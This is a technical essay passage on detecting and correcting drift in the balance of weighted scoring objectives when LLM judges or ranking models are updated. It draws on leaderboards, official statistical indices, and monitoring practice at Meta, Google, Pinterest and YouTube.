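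Language models now do much of this scoring, and their suppliers withdraw them. Artificial Analysis replaced two of its graders during version 4.0 because Google had retired the old ones. In August 2026 it replaced three more with a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly, which it attributed to more robust grading, and that rankings stayed largely the same. These results are reassuring about that one change, but the company's summary does not give the effect on each evaluation. A grader that accepts more answers on one test could change the balance between tests even if few models swap places at first.

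Several of Artificial Analysis's other practices reduce the risk. When the developers of CritPt, a physics test, improved its grading, the company regraded every model. It did the same after finding that a 60-second time limit had failed correct but slow code. For AA-Briefcase, it uses panels of three judges and has the same judge grade a given pass/fail check for every model, so a lenient judge cannot favour one model by chance. For an older customer-service test, it chose a model with downloadable weights to play the customer, partly because such a model would remain available.

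Keeping an old judge keeps scores on the same scale, but it also keeps the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct answers, this hardly matters when models score 40 percent. When they score 95 percent, those errors may be larger than the differences between the models' scores.

### Fixed goalposts in official statistics

Statisticians who compare countries have dealt with these problems for decades. The Human Development Index uses fixed *goalposts*, chosen values that count as 0 and 1. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), a life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and 85 years as 1. For income per head, the goalposts are $100 and $75,000 on a logarithmic scale. In a country with equal health and income scores, doubling income therefore raises the index as much as adding 6.8 years of life expectancy would, whatever happens in other countries.

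Indicators can still saturate when their goalposts are fixed. Nine countries were above the income limit in 2023, so further income growth doesn't directly raise their scores. UNDP intends this, because it considers extra income less and less useful for human development. Life expectancy had also passed its limit of 85 years in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino.

The European Skills Index from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, compares how well 31 countries develop and use people's skills. Its goalposts are also fixed, but its developers move them occasionally. Cedefop's *ESI 2022 Technical Report* (2022) says the goalposts should change if many countries have moved away from the worst case or reached the best. Cedefop decided against using official policy targets as goalposts, partly because countries that had passed a target would get no credit for further progress.

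Changing an indicator's goalposts, the values that count as worst and best, changes how much it counts against other indicators even if the weights stay the same. In the 2018 edition of Cedefop's index, the scale for long-term unemployment ran from 10 percent (worst) to 1 percent (best). In 2022 it ran from 5 to 0.5 percent, so each percentage point counted twice as much. The scale for graduates in jobs below their qualifications shrank only from 30 points to 25. In 2018, a one-point fall in long-term unemployment offset a 2.2-point rise in overqualification. In 2022 it offset a 3.7-point rise, although both indicators kept the same weights within their part of the index. Cedefop published the new goalposts, but a reader who checked only the weights would have missed the change.

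### Weights for equal influence

The skills index has three pillars: developing skills, bringing people into work (activation), and matching skills to jobs. Cedefop gave the pillars unequal weights because it wanted them to have equal influence. Norlén and Saisana (2018), in *The JRC Statistical Audit of the 2018 European Skills Index (ESI)*, describe how the developers started with equal weights, then lowered the weights of components that were more correlated with the rest and raised the others. The final weights were 0.30 for development, 0.30 for activation and 0.40 for matching.

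Matching needed more weight because it had little in common with the other pillars. Development and activation correlated with each other at 0.62, but matching correlated with them at only 0.28 and 0.16. The first two columns below show what these figures imply if the pillars have equal spreads and the index adds them. The real index multiplies them, but its correlations were similar.

| Correlation with the index | Equal weights | 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 | Published index, 2018 |
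|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Activation | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Matching | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In 2022, Cedefop changed the goalposts, replaced two indicators and repeated the procedure, which gave new weights of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.43. The correlations then lay between 0.72 and 0.75. Smallenbroek and Ravanos (2024) confirm in *JRC Statistical Audit of the 2024 European Skills Index* that the 2024 edition kept the 2022 weights.

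To test how much such choices matter, the auditors, Norlén and Saisana, also recalculated the 2018 ranking 12,000 times with different weights, goalposts and methods of combining the data. For 24 of the 28 countries, the rank shifted by three places or fewer, but Malta's plausible range covered 12 places. Leaderboard operators could run the same test on their scores and publish a range for each model, which would give readers more information than a single rank.

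### Comparisons over time

A single series of composite scores cannot guarantee both comparability across years and equal influence for each term. Keeping the weights and goalposts (the minimum and maximum values used to scale each term) constant makes scores from different years comparable, but each term's influence drifts as the data change. Retuning the weights restores equal influence but changes how much gain in one term offsets a loss in another, so a higher score may no longer mean progress.

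Cedefop keeps its scores comparable over time by recalculating past scores whenever it changes the rules. Its *European Skills Index 2024 Technical Report* (2024) applies the 2022 goalposts and weights to eight years of data. Norway's score rose by just 0.03 points between the 2017 and 2024 editions, while its rank fell from 7th to 17th because other countries improved more. If Cedefop had standardised the scores separately each year, Norway would have appeared to get worse.

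Leaderboards can't always do this. Regrading requires only stored answers, but a new benchmark has to be run on the old models, and some of them are no longer available. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 of its index, the model in first place was already unavailable. Epoch AI's method requires only a few models with results on both the old and new benchmarks to link them.

Someone choosing a model today is better served by a current set of tests and separate scores, but measuring progress requires a stable scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, uses its scores to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations. An unnoticed change in the balance between benchmarks would be especially harmful there, because it could look like an acceleration or hide a real one.

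## Monitoring the balance after deployment

Total scores can stay steady while the balance between objectives shifts. To detect the shift, a team needs the raw scores for every term and a *reference set*, a stored set of cases that it rescores whenever a scoring model changes. The raw scores show that a signal has grown, and the reference set shows whether the scoring model is the reason. Most existing monitoring covers only part of this, usually by checking single predictions or inputs.

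### The procedure in order

1. Log the raw score of every term, case by case and before any normalisation, with the nominal weights and the versions of the scorers and their prompts.
2. Log the mean and standard deviation that any normaliser applied to each case.
3. At launch, store a reference set of at least a few hundred cases with their scores. Also store a set of paired cases for which the designers have agreed which one should win.
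4. Score both sets twice with the launch scorers, to learn how far scores move by chance.
5. Score both sets again before a new scorer goes into use. If an outside supplier runs the scorer, do this on a schedule as well.
6. Calculate effective weights from the live log every day or week. After each rescoring, calculate the *verdict-flip rate*, the share of stored pairs whose order under the total score has reversed.
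7. Set limits on these figures that trigger an alarm.
8. Make one person responsible for the balance, with the power to stop a release.

The log needs to record how the terms vary together as well as their averages, because effective weights depend on both the size of each term's variation and how the terms move with one another. With the normaliser's figures, the team can work out the exchange rate between terms for any past day by dividing each nominal weight by the standard deviation recorded for its term.

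Logs should cover the scoring program as well as the model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that having language models debate before they judged could change many verdicts. But without a record of how the program parsed the models' answers and handled any it could not parse, nobody could tell whether the debate caused the changes.

A model's name may not identify it either, because some names are aliases that a supplier can redirect to a different model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 language models as essay graders. Several had aliases for names, so every grader scored the same 12 essays at three points during the study. One grader stopped responding partway through because its supplier had restricted access.

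Someone who maintains none of the scorers should be responsible for the balance. Each maintainer may correctly see an update as an improvement, as OpenAI did with its separate GPT-4o changes, while nobody checks how the updates together change the sum.

### Separating the two changes

The reference cases never change, so if their scores spread out, the scorer must be responsible. This gives a simple formula:

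live ratio = unit ratio × spread ratio

The live ratio is a signal's current standard deviation on live cases divided by its standard deviation on live cases at launch. The unit ratio is the same calculation on the reference set. The spread ratio is the live ratio divided by the unit ratio, and it measures how much the variation among the live cases themselves has changed since launch.

| Standard deviation of helpfulness | At launch | Now | Ratio |
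|---|---|---|---|
| Live cases | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reference set (change of units) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remainder (change of spread) | – | – | 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0 |

In this example, one old point of helpfulness now offsets 1.5 units of safety instead of 1. If the designers want to keep this rate constant, they only need to correct for the factor of 1.5.

If the old scorer is still available, the team can score a sample of live cases with both versions. In this example, the old version would give a standard deviation of 2.0 and the new one 3.0, so the unit ratio is again 1.5. This method is better because it measures the stretch on the cases the system now handles.

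### When the stretch is not uniform

A single unit ratio works only if the new scorer scales every gap between scores by the same factor. To check this, the team can plot the new reference scores against the old ones and fit a regression line. If the points lie close to the line, its slope is the unit ratio.

If the points scatter, the slope is smaller than the ratio of the standard deviations, because it equals that ratio times the correlation between old and new scores. With a ratio of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the slope is 1.2. An old point is then worth about 1.2 new points on average, and the new scores also contain variation, with a standard deviation of 0.9, that the old scores don't explain. This may be noise, or the new scorer may notice things that the old one missed. Human judgements of the reference cases can help to settle which. (Noise in the old scores also lowers the slope,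 so it helps to average several runs.)

If the points follow a curve, the team should fit separate slopes to different parts of the scale. For example, a recalibrated harm score might triple the gaps between scores near the top of the scale and barely change them near the bottom. Dividing every score by the same number would then not restore the old trade-off between harm and the other objectives.

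Real model updates don't always stretch the score scale uniformly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. For the Qwen and Gemma models, a linear conversion from old to new scores explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Randomness in the models' scoring explained some of the remaining variation, but not all of it, because two versions agreed on the ranking less than two runs of the same version did.

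The third update, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, failed differently. The new version gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. In a weighted sum, a term based on these scores would lose nearly all its effective weight as soon as the model was updated, and no conversion could recover the differences missing from the scores.

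Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scoring calls that checks for the most serious fault first. If more than half the scores share one value, or the scorer barely separates sound cases from flawed ones, the team should not use the scorer. If the ranking has changed by more than chance would explain, converting the old scores will not help. Conversion is appropriate only if the scores have shifted but the ranking has held. Zhang and Yang chose the limits by convention after seeing some of the data, so another team should treat them as a starting point.

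### How many cases to store

For scores that follow a bell curve, the relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2n), where n is the number of cases. Heavy tails make this error larger. The third column below assumes an exponential distribution, in which most scores are small and a few are very large.

| Cases or pairs | Error in standard deviation, bell curve | Error in standard deviation, heavy tail | Error in a verdict-flip rate of 15% |
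|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 4.5% | 1.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.5 points |

These are standard errors, so about one estimate in three will be off by more. Comparing two separate live samples of 200 cases raises the error from 5 to 7 percent. The reference set gives a smaller error because both versions score the same cases, so most of the sampling error cancels out. With 200 cases and a correlation of 0.95 between old and new scores, the error in the unit ratio is about 2 percent.

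Fewer cases may be enough to detect a large shift in average scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found a difference of up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring 20 essays reliably detected four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift needed about 100. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how cases compare with each other, so monitoring averages can't replace monitoring spread.

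If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The team should therefore add dangerous answers to the reference set on purpose. It should report their scores separately, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the standard deviation.

### What to test, and with which test

Tests on the inputs don't detect a change of units, because users' requests stay the same when a company replaces its scorer. Tests on the total can also miss opposite changes in two terms. Suppose helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated, and the variance of helpfulness falls from 1.6 to 0.4 while that of safety rises from 0.4 to 1.6. The total's variance stays at 2, even though the effective weight of helpfulness falls from 80 to 20 percent.

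Even testing each term's distribution separately misses a change in the correlation between terms. Such a change alters the effective weights but leaves each term's distribution the same. The team therefore has to track the effective weights directly and use distribution tests as a supplement.

Engineers commonly use three such tests. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases below each score. The *population stability index* sorts scores into bands and adds up the changes in each band's share of cases. A *cumulative sum* keeps a running total of small deviations and triggers an alarm when the total passes a limit. To detect a change in spread, it should add up squared deviations from the launch mean.

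The table compares them with a plain ratio of standard deviations when the helpfulness scores stretch by a factor of 1.5. It assumes normally distributed scores, samples of 200 cases and ten bands.

| Test | Usual limit | Result after the stretch | Common cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.136 | About 0.10, so it often misses | Very large samples |
| Population stability index | 0.25 | About 0.19, so it often misses | Small samples |
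| Ratio of standard deviations | Outside 0.87 to 1.15 | About 1.5, alarm | Heavy tails |
| Cumulative sum of squares | 40, with an allowance of 1.46 per case | Alarm after about 50 cases | Heavy tails, similar cases arriving together |

Sample size strongly affects the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the population stability index. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a stretch of 2.5 percent, which few teams would care about. With 200 cases in each sample, the population stability index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. None of the four methods can distinguish a change of units from a change of spread when applied to live scores.

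Repeating a test also causes false alarms. A test with a 5 percent error rate, run daily on one unchanged signal, gives about 18 false alarms a year. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test at every new observation in streams of scores from a language-model judge. This produced false alarms in 75 percent of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67 percent on another.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1. Each time the judge rescores a stored case, the program bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human score has changed. If the gap hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake rarely grows a hundredfold, so false alarms at that level stay rare however often anyone checks. The method gave false alarms in 3 percent of unchanged streams. When a slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, the method detected the change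 in 97 and 83 percent of streams on the two datasets. A version of the cumulative sum, tuned to give few false alarms, detected it in only 8 and 40 percent.

The number of stored cases mattered as much as the method. With 50 cases and one rescoring for every 20 live items, Li's program detected the lenient judge in 7 percent of streams. When the new judge was much harsher, the program with the same settings wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 streams on the first dataset, because the monitor of live quality reacted first. With 200 cases and one rescoring for every 5 items, it correctly attributed them to the judge in all 60. Li's monitor, like Sunkavalli's, tracks averages, so a team that wants to protect the balance would have to track squared deviations instead.

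### Monitoring at Meta, Pinterest and Google

Meta runs more than 1,000 machine-learning models for Instagram. Quality problems used to go unnoticed, partly because teams had no common definition of a healthy prediction. The company now tracks two figures for each prediction in real time. *Calibration* is the predicted rate of an action divided by the actual rate, and should be close to 1. *Normalised entropy* is the model's error divided by the error from always predicting the average rate, so a value of 1 means the model is no better than using the average.

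A model counts as stable only if all its predictions stay within healthy limits on both figures. A central registry holds these limits, along with each model's purpose and importance. Before the registry existed, an on-call engineer had to ask a model's owner how urgent a fault was. Meta reports that teams have since found previously hidden problems.

Calibration, the ratio of predicted to actual outcomes, can separate the two kinds of change without a reference set. If predicted and actual likes both double, calibration stays at 1 and users have changed. If only the predictions double, it rises to 2 and the problem is in the model. This works for likes and clicks, which the company can count, but not for the helpfulness of an answer.

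However, Meta's measure does not track the balance between terms. Every prediction can stay accurate while one of them starts to vary twice as much as before. The measure can also miss small errors that combine. If the healthy range were 0.9 to 1.1, one prediction at the top and another at the bottom would change the exchange rate between them by 22 percent without triggering an alert.

Meta's Snapshot Validator program tests each new version of an advertising model on held-out data before it serves traffic. The program covers more than 90 percent of the models that rank ads and has cut the number of corrupted versions by 74 percent in two years. Meta's engineers also warn that small shifts are hard to tell from ordinary changes in traffic and can accumulate. If each update stretched a signal by 2 percent, 35 updates would double it, though no version would look very different from the one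 before. Each new version should therefore be compared with the version used at launch.

In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest measure the balance more directly by dividing the size of each weighted prediction by the combined size of all of them. Two predictions, for saving a post and for viewing related posts, make up almost 90 percent of the score that ranks the home feed. They note that recommendation systems often update the ranking model but keep the same weights for long periods, so the weights can become outdated. Their measure would also give a large share to a term that is equally large for every post, even though such a term doesn't affect the ranking, so a team should also calculate effective weights.

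In October 2019, a monitor of this general kind caught a serious fault at Google. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an alert that one input to a recommendation model had suddenly lost influence. A separate team produced that input, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many cases. After an engineer retrained the model, it relied on two other inputs instead, and its accuracy recovered.

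The monitor tracked *attributions*, the amounts by which each input raises or lowers a prediction, and compared their average size with a baseline. In a weighted sum, a term's attribution is typically its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the average size of its attributions grows with the term's spread. Taly and Sato acknowledge that in a plain sum, this measure misses changes in how the inputs vary together.

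### Default alarms in cloud services

Cloud companies sell similar monitoring, but a team that relied on the default alarms could miss large changes in balance. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists updates to an upstream model among the causes of changed attributions. The monitoring runs every 24 hours by default. According to *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, the service compares old and new distributions of numerical inputs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a default limit of 0.3. Tripling the standard deviation of a bell-shaped signal would produce a divergence of only about 0.27, so even the new helpfulness model in the running example would probably not trigger an alarm.

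Amazon's attribution monitor mainly compares the order of the inputs by influence. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula for the monitor's score and the threshold for an alert. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and the service raises an alert below 0.90. In an example about college admissions, the order of three inputs reverses and the score drops to 0.69. But if two terms went from equal influence to 90 and 10 percent, the score would still be 1. If they went from 60 and 40 percent to 10 and 90, it would be 0.91, also too high for an alert. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* offers the same kind of score as a preview feature.

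Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers in July 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements that calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the population stability index for every input. One of them alerts by default when more than 30 percent of inputs have drifted. If the inputs are the five terms of a formula, a single drifting term is only 20 percent of them, so it would not trigger the alert however far it had moved.

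Teams can change these limits, and the services were not designed for weighted sums of rewards. A team that uses one of these services should set a limit for each reward term and add effective weights as a custom measure.

### Reward curves during training

Researchers who train language models on several rewards often plot each reward separately. *GHPO* (2025) plots format and accuracy, and the format reward saturates near its maximum early in training. *DVAO* plots the standard deviation of each reward as well as its average, and the standard deviation of the length reward falls sharply as that reward approaches its target. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) uses a window of ten training steps to guide weights because figures from single steps are too noisy.

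An engineer can spot saturation in such curves but cannot calculate effective weights from them, because the curves do not show how the rewards vary together. The training program already has every answer's rewards in memory, so it could log effective weights at each step with almost no extra computation. With GRPO, the program should calculate these weights within each group of answers to the same prompt.

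However, reward curves do not measure the quality of the finished model. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compares training methods with noticeably different reward curves, some smooth and others fluctuating, but these differences did not necessarily lead to large gaps in how well the final models matched human preferences. A team should therefore also test saved versions of the model on the paired cases.

### A drill

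The simplest way to test an alarm is to cause the fault it should detect. The team makes a copy of the system that serves no users, feeds it recorded requests and multiplies one term's raw scores by 1.5. Meta already replays recorded traffic to copies of its services to test how much load they can carry, and the same setup would work for testing alarms.

A second run should keep the scorer unchanged and give the copy more varied cases. The table shows the expected readings for the running example if helpfulness and safety start out equal and the stored pairs are random.

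| Reading | Before | Scores multiplied by 1.5 | Cases 1.5 times as varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of helpfulness, live cases | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness, reference set | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Effective weight of helpfulness | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Verdict-flip rate | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The drill also tests whether enough pairs are stored. With a 5 percent limit on the verdict-flip rate, 200 stored pairs will trigger the alarm in only about three drills out of four, because the true rate is just above the limit. With 1,000 pairs, the alarm will sound in about 19 drills out of 20. Storing more pairs with close totals also makes the test more sensitive, because their verdicts flip first.

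Any normaliser should be running during the drill to confirm that the alarm uses the raw scores. A drill can also expose simpler faults, such as a rescoring job that returns saved scores instead of calling the new scorer, or an alert that goes to someone who has left the company.

### When the reference set no longer resembles use

The weakest point of the procedure is the reference set, which shows only how a scorer treats old cases. Zhang and Yang tested their audit on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal met the acceptance threshold in 12.5 percent of cases on 48 stored proposals, but in 33 percent on a larger pool. The reference set can also overstate a change. The newer Gemma model appeared stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the stored proposals, but on the larger pool the difference was only 0.11 and could have been chance.

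As use changes, the reference set can cover a smaller share of live cases. Suppose the reference scores run from −3 to 3 and the live cases become twice as varied. About 13 percent of live cases would then fall outside the range in which the team measured the stretch. The unit ratio may still be right for those cases, but the reference set provides no evidence that it is. Tracking the share of live cases outside that range is an easy way to tell when the set needs new material.

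A change confined to one subject is also easy to miss. If a new scorer treats only programming questions differently and they make up 5 percent of the reference set, the other 95 percent will hide most of the effect. Li's program pools all subjects to limit costs, and Li acknowledges that this makes such changes harder to detect. Reporting the unit ratio separately for important subjects helps, but each subject needs its own few hundred cases.

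The team should add recent cases regularly and keep the old ones. A new case has scores only from the scorer in use when it is added and later ones, not from the launch scorer. The team can still relate the scales from different periods by multiplying the unit ratios of successive updates. For example, ratios of 1.5 and 1.2 give a combined ratio of 1.8. Errors accumulate with each update included.

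The team cannot tell from scores on fresh cases alone whether the scorer is less accurate on new kinds of request. People's standards can also change, and then the stored human verdicts go out of date. To find either problem, the team has to ask people to judge a sample of recent cases and compare their judgements with the scores.

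## Restoring the intended balance

In the earlier example, live helpfulness scores vary 3.0 times as much as at launch, with a unit ratio of 1.5 and a spread ratio of 2.0. If monitoring raises an alarm, the team can undo the change of units by dividing the helpfulness weight by 1.5. Whether to correct for the change of spread depends on what the system is for, so whoever owns the objectives should decide.

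### Why dividing by 3.0 overcorrects

Dividing by the whole ratio of 3.0 would make the scores look as they did at launch. The table compares the options, assuming that the scores are bell-shaped and uncorrelated, both weights were 1 before the alarm, and safety is unchanged. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the one the launch exchange rate would give.

| Helpfulness weight | Safety given up for one old unit of helpfulness | Helpfulness's share of the variance | Random pairs with the wrong verdict |
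|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.5 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 0.67 (divided by 1.5) | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.33 (divided by 3.0) | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |

Dividing by 3.0 is therefore worse than doing nothing. An answer that leads by 1.5 old units of helpfulness and trails by 1 unit of safety should win by 0.5, but after the overcorrection it loses by 0.25 (0.75 − 1 = −0.25).

With the right correction, helpfulness still accounts for 80 percent of the variance, up from 50 percent at launch. If the designers chose the weights to set an exchange rate between the objectives, no further change is needed. If they wanted the two objectives to contribute equally, they can halve the weight on helpfulness again, but a unit of helpfulness will then justify half as much loss of safety. Because this is a deliberate reweighting, the log should record who decided it and why.

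A ranking system recovers at the first request after the fix. If a model has already trained on the wrong balance, the team may have to go back to a version saved before the scorer changed.

### Rolling back the scorer or mapping its scores

Going back to the old scorer restores every old verdict at once, even if the team doesn't yet understand the fault. It is also the only safe choice when the new scorer has stopped distinguishing between cases, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did with research proposals. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt for that model, the spread of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 but was still at least 42 percent below its predecessor's. The same update did not cause this problem on 48 code-review tasks, so a team could roll back for one kind of input and keep the new version for another.

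If the team returns to the old scorer, it gives up whatever the new one does better, and an outside supplier may have withdrawn the old one. The team can instead keep the new scorer and convert its scores to the old scale. A linear map multiplies each score by a fixed number and adds a constant. It needs few stored cases, but it is accurate only if the new scorer stretched every part of the scale equally.

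An order-preserving map drops that assumption. The usual method, *isotonic regression*, sorts the stored cases by new score and averages neighbouring old scores wherever they are out of order. If the old scores in that order are 2, 5, 4 and 9, the map returns 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 9. The two middle cases now tie on helpfulness, so their ranking in a weighted sum depends only on the other terms. *RELAY* (2026) breaks such ties by adding a billionth of the raw score. It deals with a search system that is partway through re-encoding its documents with a new model. The re-encoded documents may score systematically higher and crowd out relevant documents that still have the old encoding. Using one map per version keeps the order within each version and changes only comparisons between versions.

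How well a map works depends on how much the scorer's ranking has changed. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge of proposals, an order-preserving map cut disagreements about the acceptance threshold from 33 to 19 percent of cases. For the Qwen update, the best map reduced the average error only from 0.833 to 0.811 points, and for Gemma, every map that Zhang and Yang tried gave worse results than using no map. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and a constant shift cannot reproduce that change.

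*MUSE* (2026) describes a system that Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, uses in production. Retraining a model shifts its scores and invalidates the thresholds that hundreds of clients have set, so Feedzai maps each model's output to a stable reference distribution, and clients can keep their thresholds. If a company continually refitted such a map to live transactions, a real increase in fraud would disappear from the scores, as it would with percentiles. Fitting the map once per model, on stored transactions that both the old and new versions have scored, avoids this.

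The stored cases also have to resemble the ones that reach the weighted sum. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a Microsoft advertising system in which a model predicts whether an ad is relevant, a filter removes some ads, and the rest go to an auction. At the model's output, predicted and actual relevance differed by an average of 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in another. After the filter, the same model's gaps were 7.84 and 8.09 points. Among ads with the same score, those that passed the filter were less relevant than those it removed.

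Somani and colleagues fitted an order-preserving map to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filter, and tested it on 5 percent of searches for 20 days. The gaps before the auction fell to 3.14 and 2.34 points. Users saw 3.1 and 9.2 percent fewer ads and clicked on a larger share of them, with no significant change in revenue. The researchers could find this fault because they had relevance labels for ads at every stage. A reference set alone would not have revealed it. They advise refitting the map whenever the surviving ads change, including when the correction itself changes them.

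### Capping a term

A cap limits how much any one term can add to the total. It takes little effort to implement and works against faults that nobody has foreseen. A cap on Facebook's post scores, for instance, would have kept the highest scores low enough for its demotions to be effective.

A cap does not restore the exchange rate between objectives for scores below it, and the share of answers that reach it changes with the scale. Suppose the team capped helpfulness at 3 points above average at launch, when the standard deviation was 1. About one answer in 700 reached the cap. With a standard deviation of 3.0, about one in six does, and all of those answers count as equally helpful. Dividing the scores by 1.5 before applying the cap reduces the share to one in 15. Capping a penalty, like clipping it, removes differences in severity among the worst failures. Caps therefore suit terms that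 reward something, as a backstop to one of the other remedies.

### How YouTube retunes its weights

If the scorer's ranking has changed, or several signals have moved at once, correcting each scale separately may not be enough. The team can instead search for new weights that produce the results it wants. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube's engineers frequently had to search for new weights by hand after adding a feature or changing a model's architecture, which slowed development.

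Their system ranks videos by a main objective, long-term user satisfaction, plus weighted secondary objectives. Small neural networks predict how much each objective would gain if the user clicked on a video instead of leaving the page. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It collects recent user sessions, in which it has occasionally moved a randomly chosen video to the top.
2. It retrains the networks on those sessions.
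3. For the randomly promoted videos, it calculates the correlation between the combined score and each secondary outcome. It picks the weights that add least to the main score while keeping every correlation above a set minimum.
4. It ranks videos with the new weights.

The random promotions matter because the videos that the system already favours would give a biased test.

In live tests, a simplified version with fixed weights improved the satisfaction metric by 0.21 percent over the previous system, and a better model of clicking added 0.66 percent. The balance was still unstable, so the engineers introduced the automatic weights. In the one direct comparison they report, the same architecture change moved a secondary objective by 13.15 percent before the automatic weights were introduced and by 1.46 percent afterwards.

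This rule corrects for a change of units. Suppose the main and secondary predictions are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the secondary outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with its own prediction and none with the main one. For the combined score to have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the secondary outcome, the secondary weight must be at least 0.75. If a new model triples the secondary predictions, the required weight falls to 0.25 and the ranking stays the same. But the required weight also falls to 0.25 if the predictions tripled because the secondary outcomes really became three times as varied, so the rule cancels real changes in spread, as standardising does.

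*Automated Constraint Targeting* (*ACT*; Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later YouTube system that chooses weights to keep each secondary metric at or above a minimum level, called a guardrail. For a small fraction of requests, the system shows two randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records what users do. To test a set of weights, it determines which video in each pair would rank higher under those weights and averages the metric over the higher-ranked videos. It searches a grid of possible weights, discards those that miss a guardrail, and keeps the smallest that remain. A metric that would meet its guardrail anyway gets a weight of zero. The process repeats on a regular schedule, for example daily.

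The engineers tested the system on a version of the ranking model they had altered to lower a guardrail metric. The metric fell by 13.40 percent with a fixed weight chosen by hand and by 2.25 percent with automatic weights. The smaller drop is still nearly three times the 0.8 percent by which routine retraining typically moves the metric. For a second metric, the change shrank from +0.39 to +0.03 percent. Chang and colleagues present this as a corrected drop, but both figures are increases, so the result is weaker evidence that the system enforces a minimum.

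The method depends on its offline predictions, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual change in the first metric across 100 past A/B tests. That leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The method also sets separate weights for each experiment. Otherwise, a new model could appear to improve satisfaction merely by doing worse on a secondary objective.

### How Pinterest chooses weights for each request

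PRL-PUTS, the Pinterest system that Zhou and colleagues describe, chooses weights separately for each request. It controls only the weights on saving a post and on viewing related posts, and works as follows:

1. For 1.25 percent of requests, it picks one of 49 pairs of weights at random and records the result.
2. It trains a model on 14 days of these records to predict, for a given user and pair of weights, the chance of at least one save and of at least one related view.
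3. For each new request, it picks the pair with the highest value of α × chance of a view + (1 − α) × chance of a save.
4. Engineers test 25 values of α on a further week of records, and managers choose one from the resulting curve.

The setting α determines how much one real outcome counts relative to another. At α = 0.24, one more request with a save counts as much as 0.76/0.24 ≈ 3.2 more requests with a related view, however large the ranking model's predictions are.

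In a two-week live test, α = 0.24 raised saves by 0.66 percent, related views by 0.30 percent and successful sessions by 0.13 percent. With α = 0.17, saves rose by 2.26 percent while related views fell by 0.21 percent. The offline tests had predicted the direction of the trade-off well but its size less well, with forecast gains of 0.31 percent in saves and 1.18 percent in views for α = 0.24. When the engineers gave every user the average of the weights the system had chosen, saves fell by 0.24 percent, so the gains seem to come from adapting the weights to each request.

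Pinterest retrains its ranking model often, and Zhou and colleagues say that this does not normally invalidate the learned weights. The weights need retraining if engineers add or remove one of the two predictions, or if the predictions shift so much that the learned link between requests and weights no longer holds. Until they are retrained, the system falls back on its fixed production weights.

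Engineers tuned the fallback's fixed weights on older predictions too, so a shift large enough to invalidate the learned weights probably invalidates the fixed ones as well. Zhou and colleagues don't say how large a shift is too large. Pinterest could set a limit on the unit ratio for each prediction, and use that ratio to correct the fixed weights while it retrains.

Some companies replace the weighted sum. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*, trained a small network to combine predictions for the Chinese platform Kuaishou. The training rewards the network for ranking items that users bought or liked above items they didn't, so only the order of the final scores matters. In a five-day live test, purchases rose by 2.6 percent. Retraining such a network should adjust for a prediction whose scale has stretched, but the network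 has no explicit weight for each objective that people can inspect.

### Limits in place of weights

Designers who care about a maximum rate of failure can state it directly. They ask for the most helpful policy whose answers are harmful at most 1 percent of the time, and let the program find the weight. This weight is called a *multiplier*. After each round of training, the program updates it:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step × (measured rate − limit)

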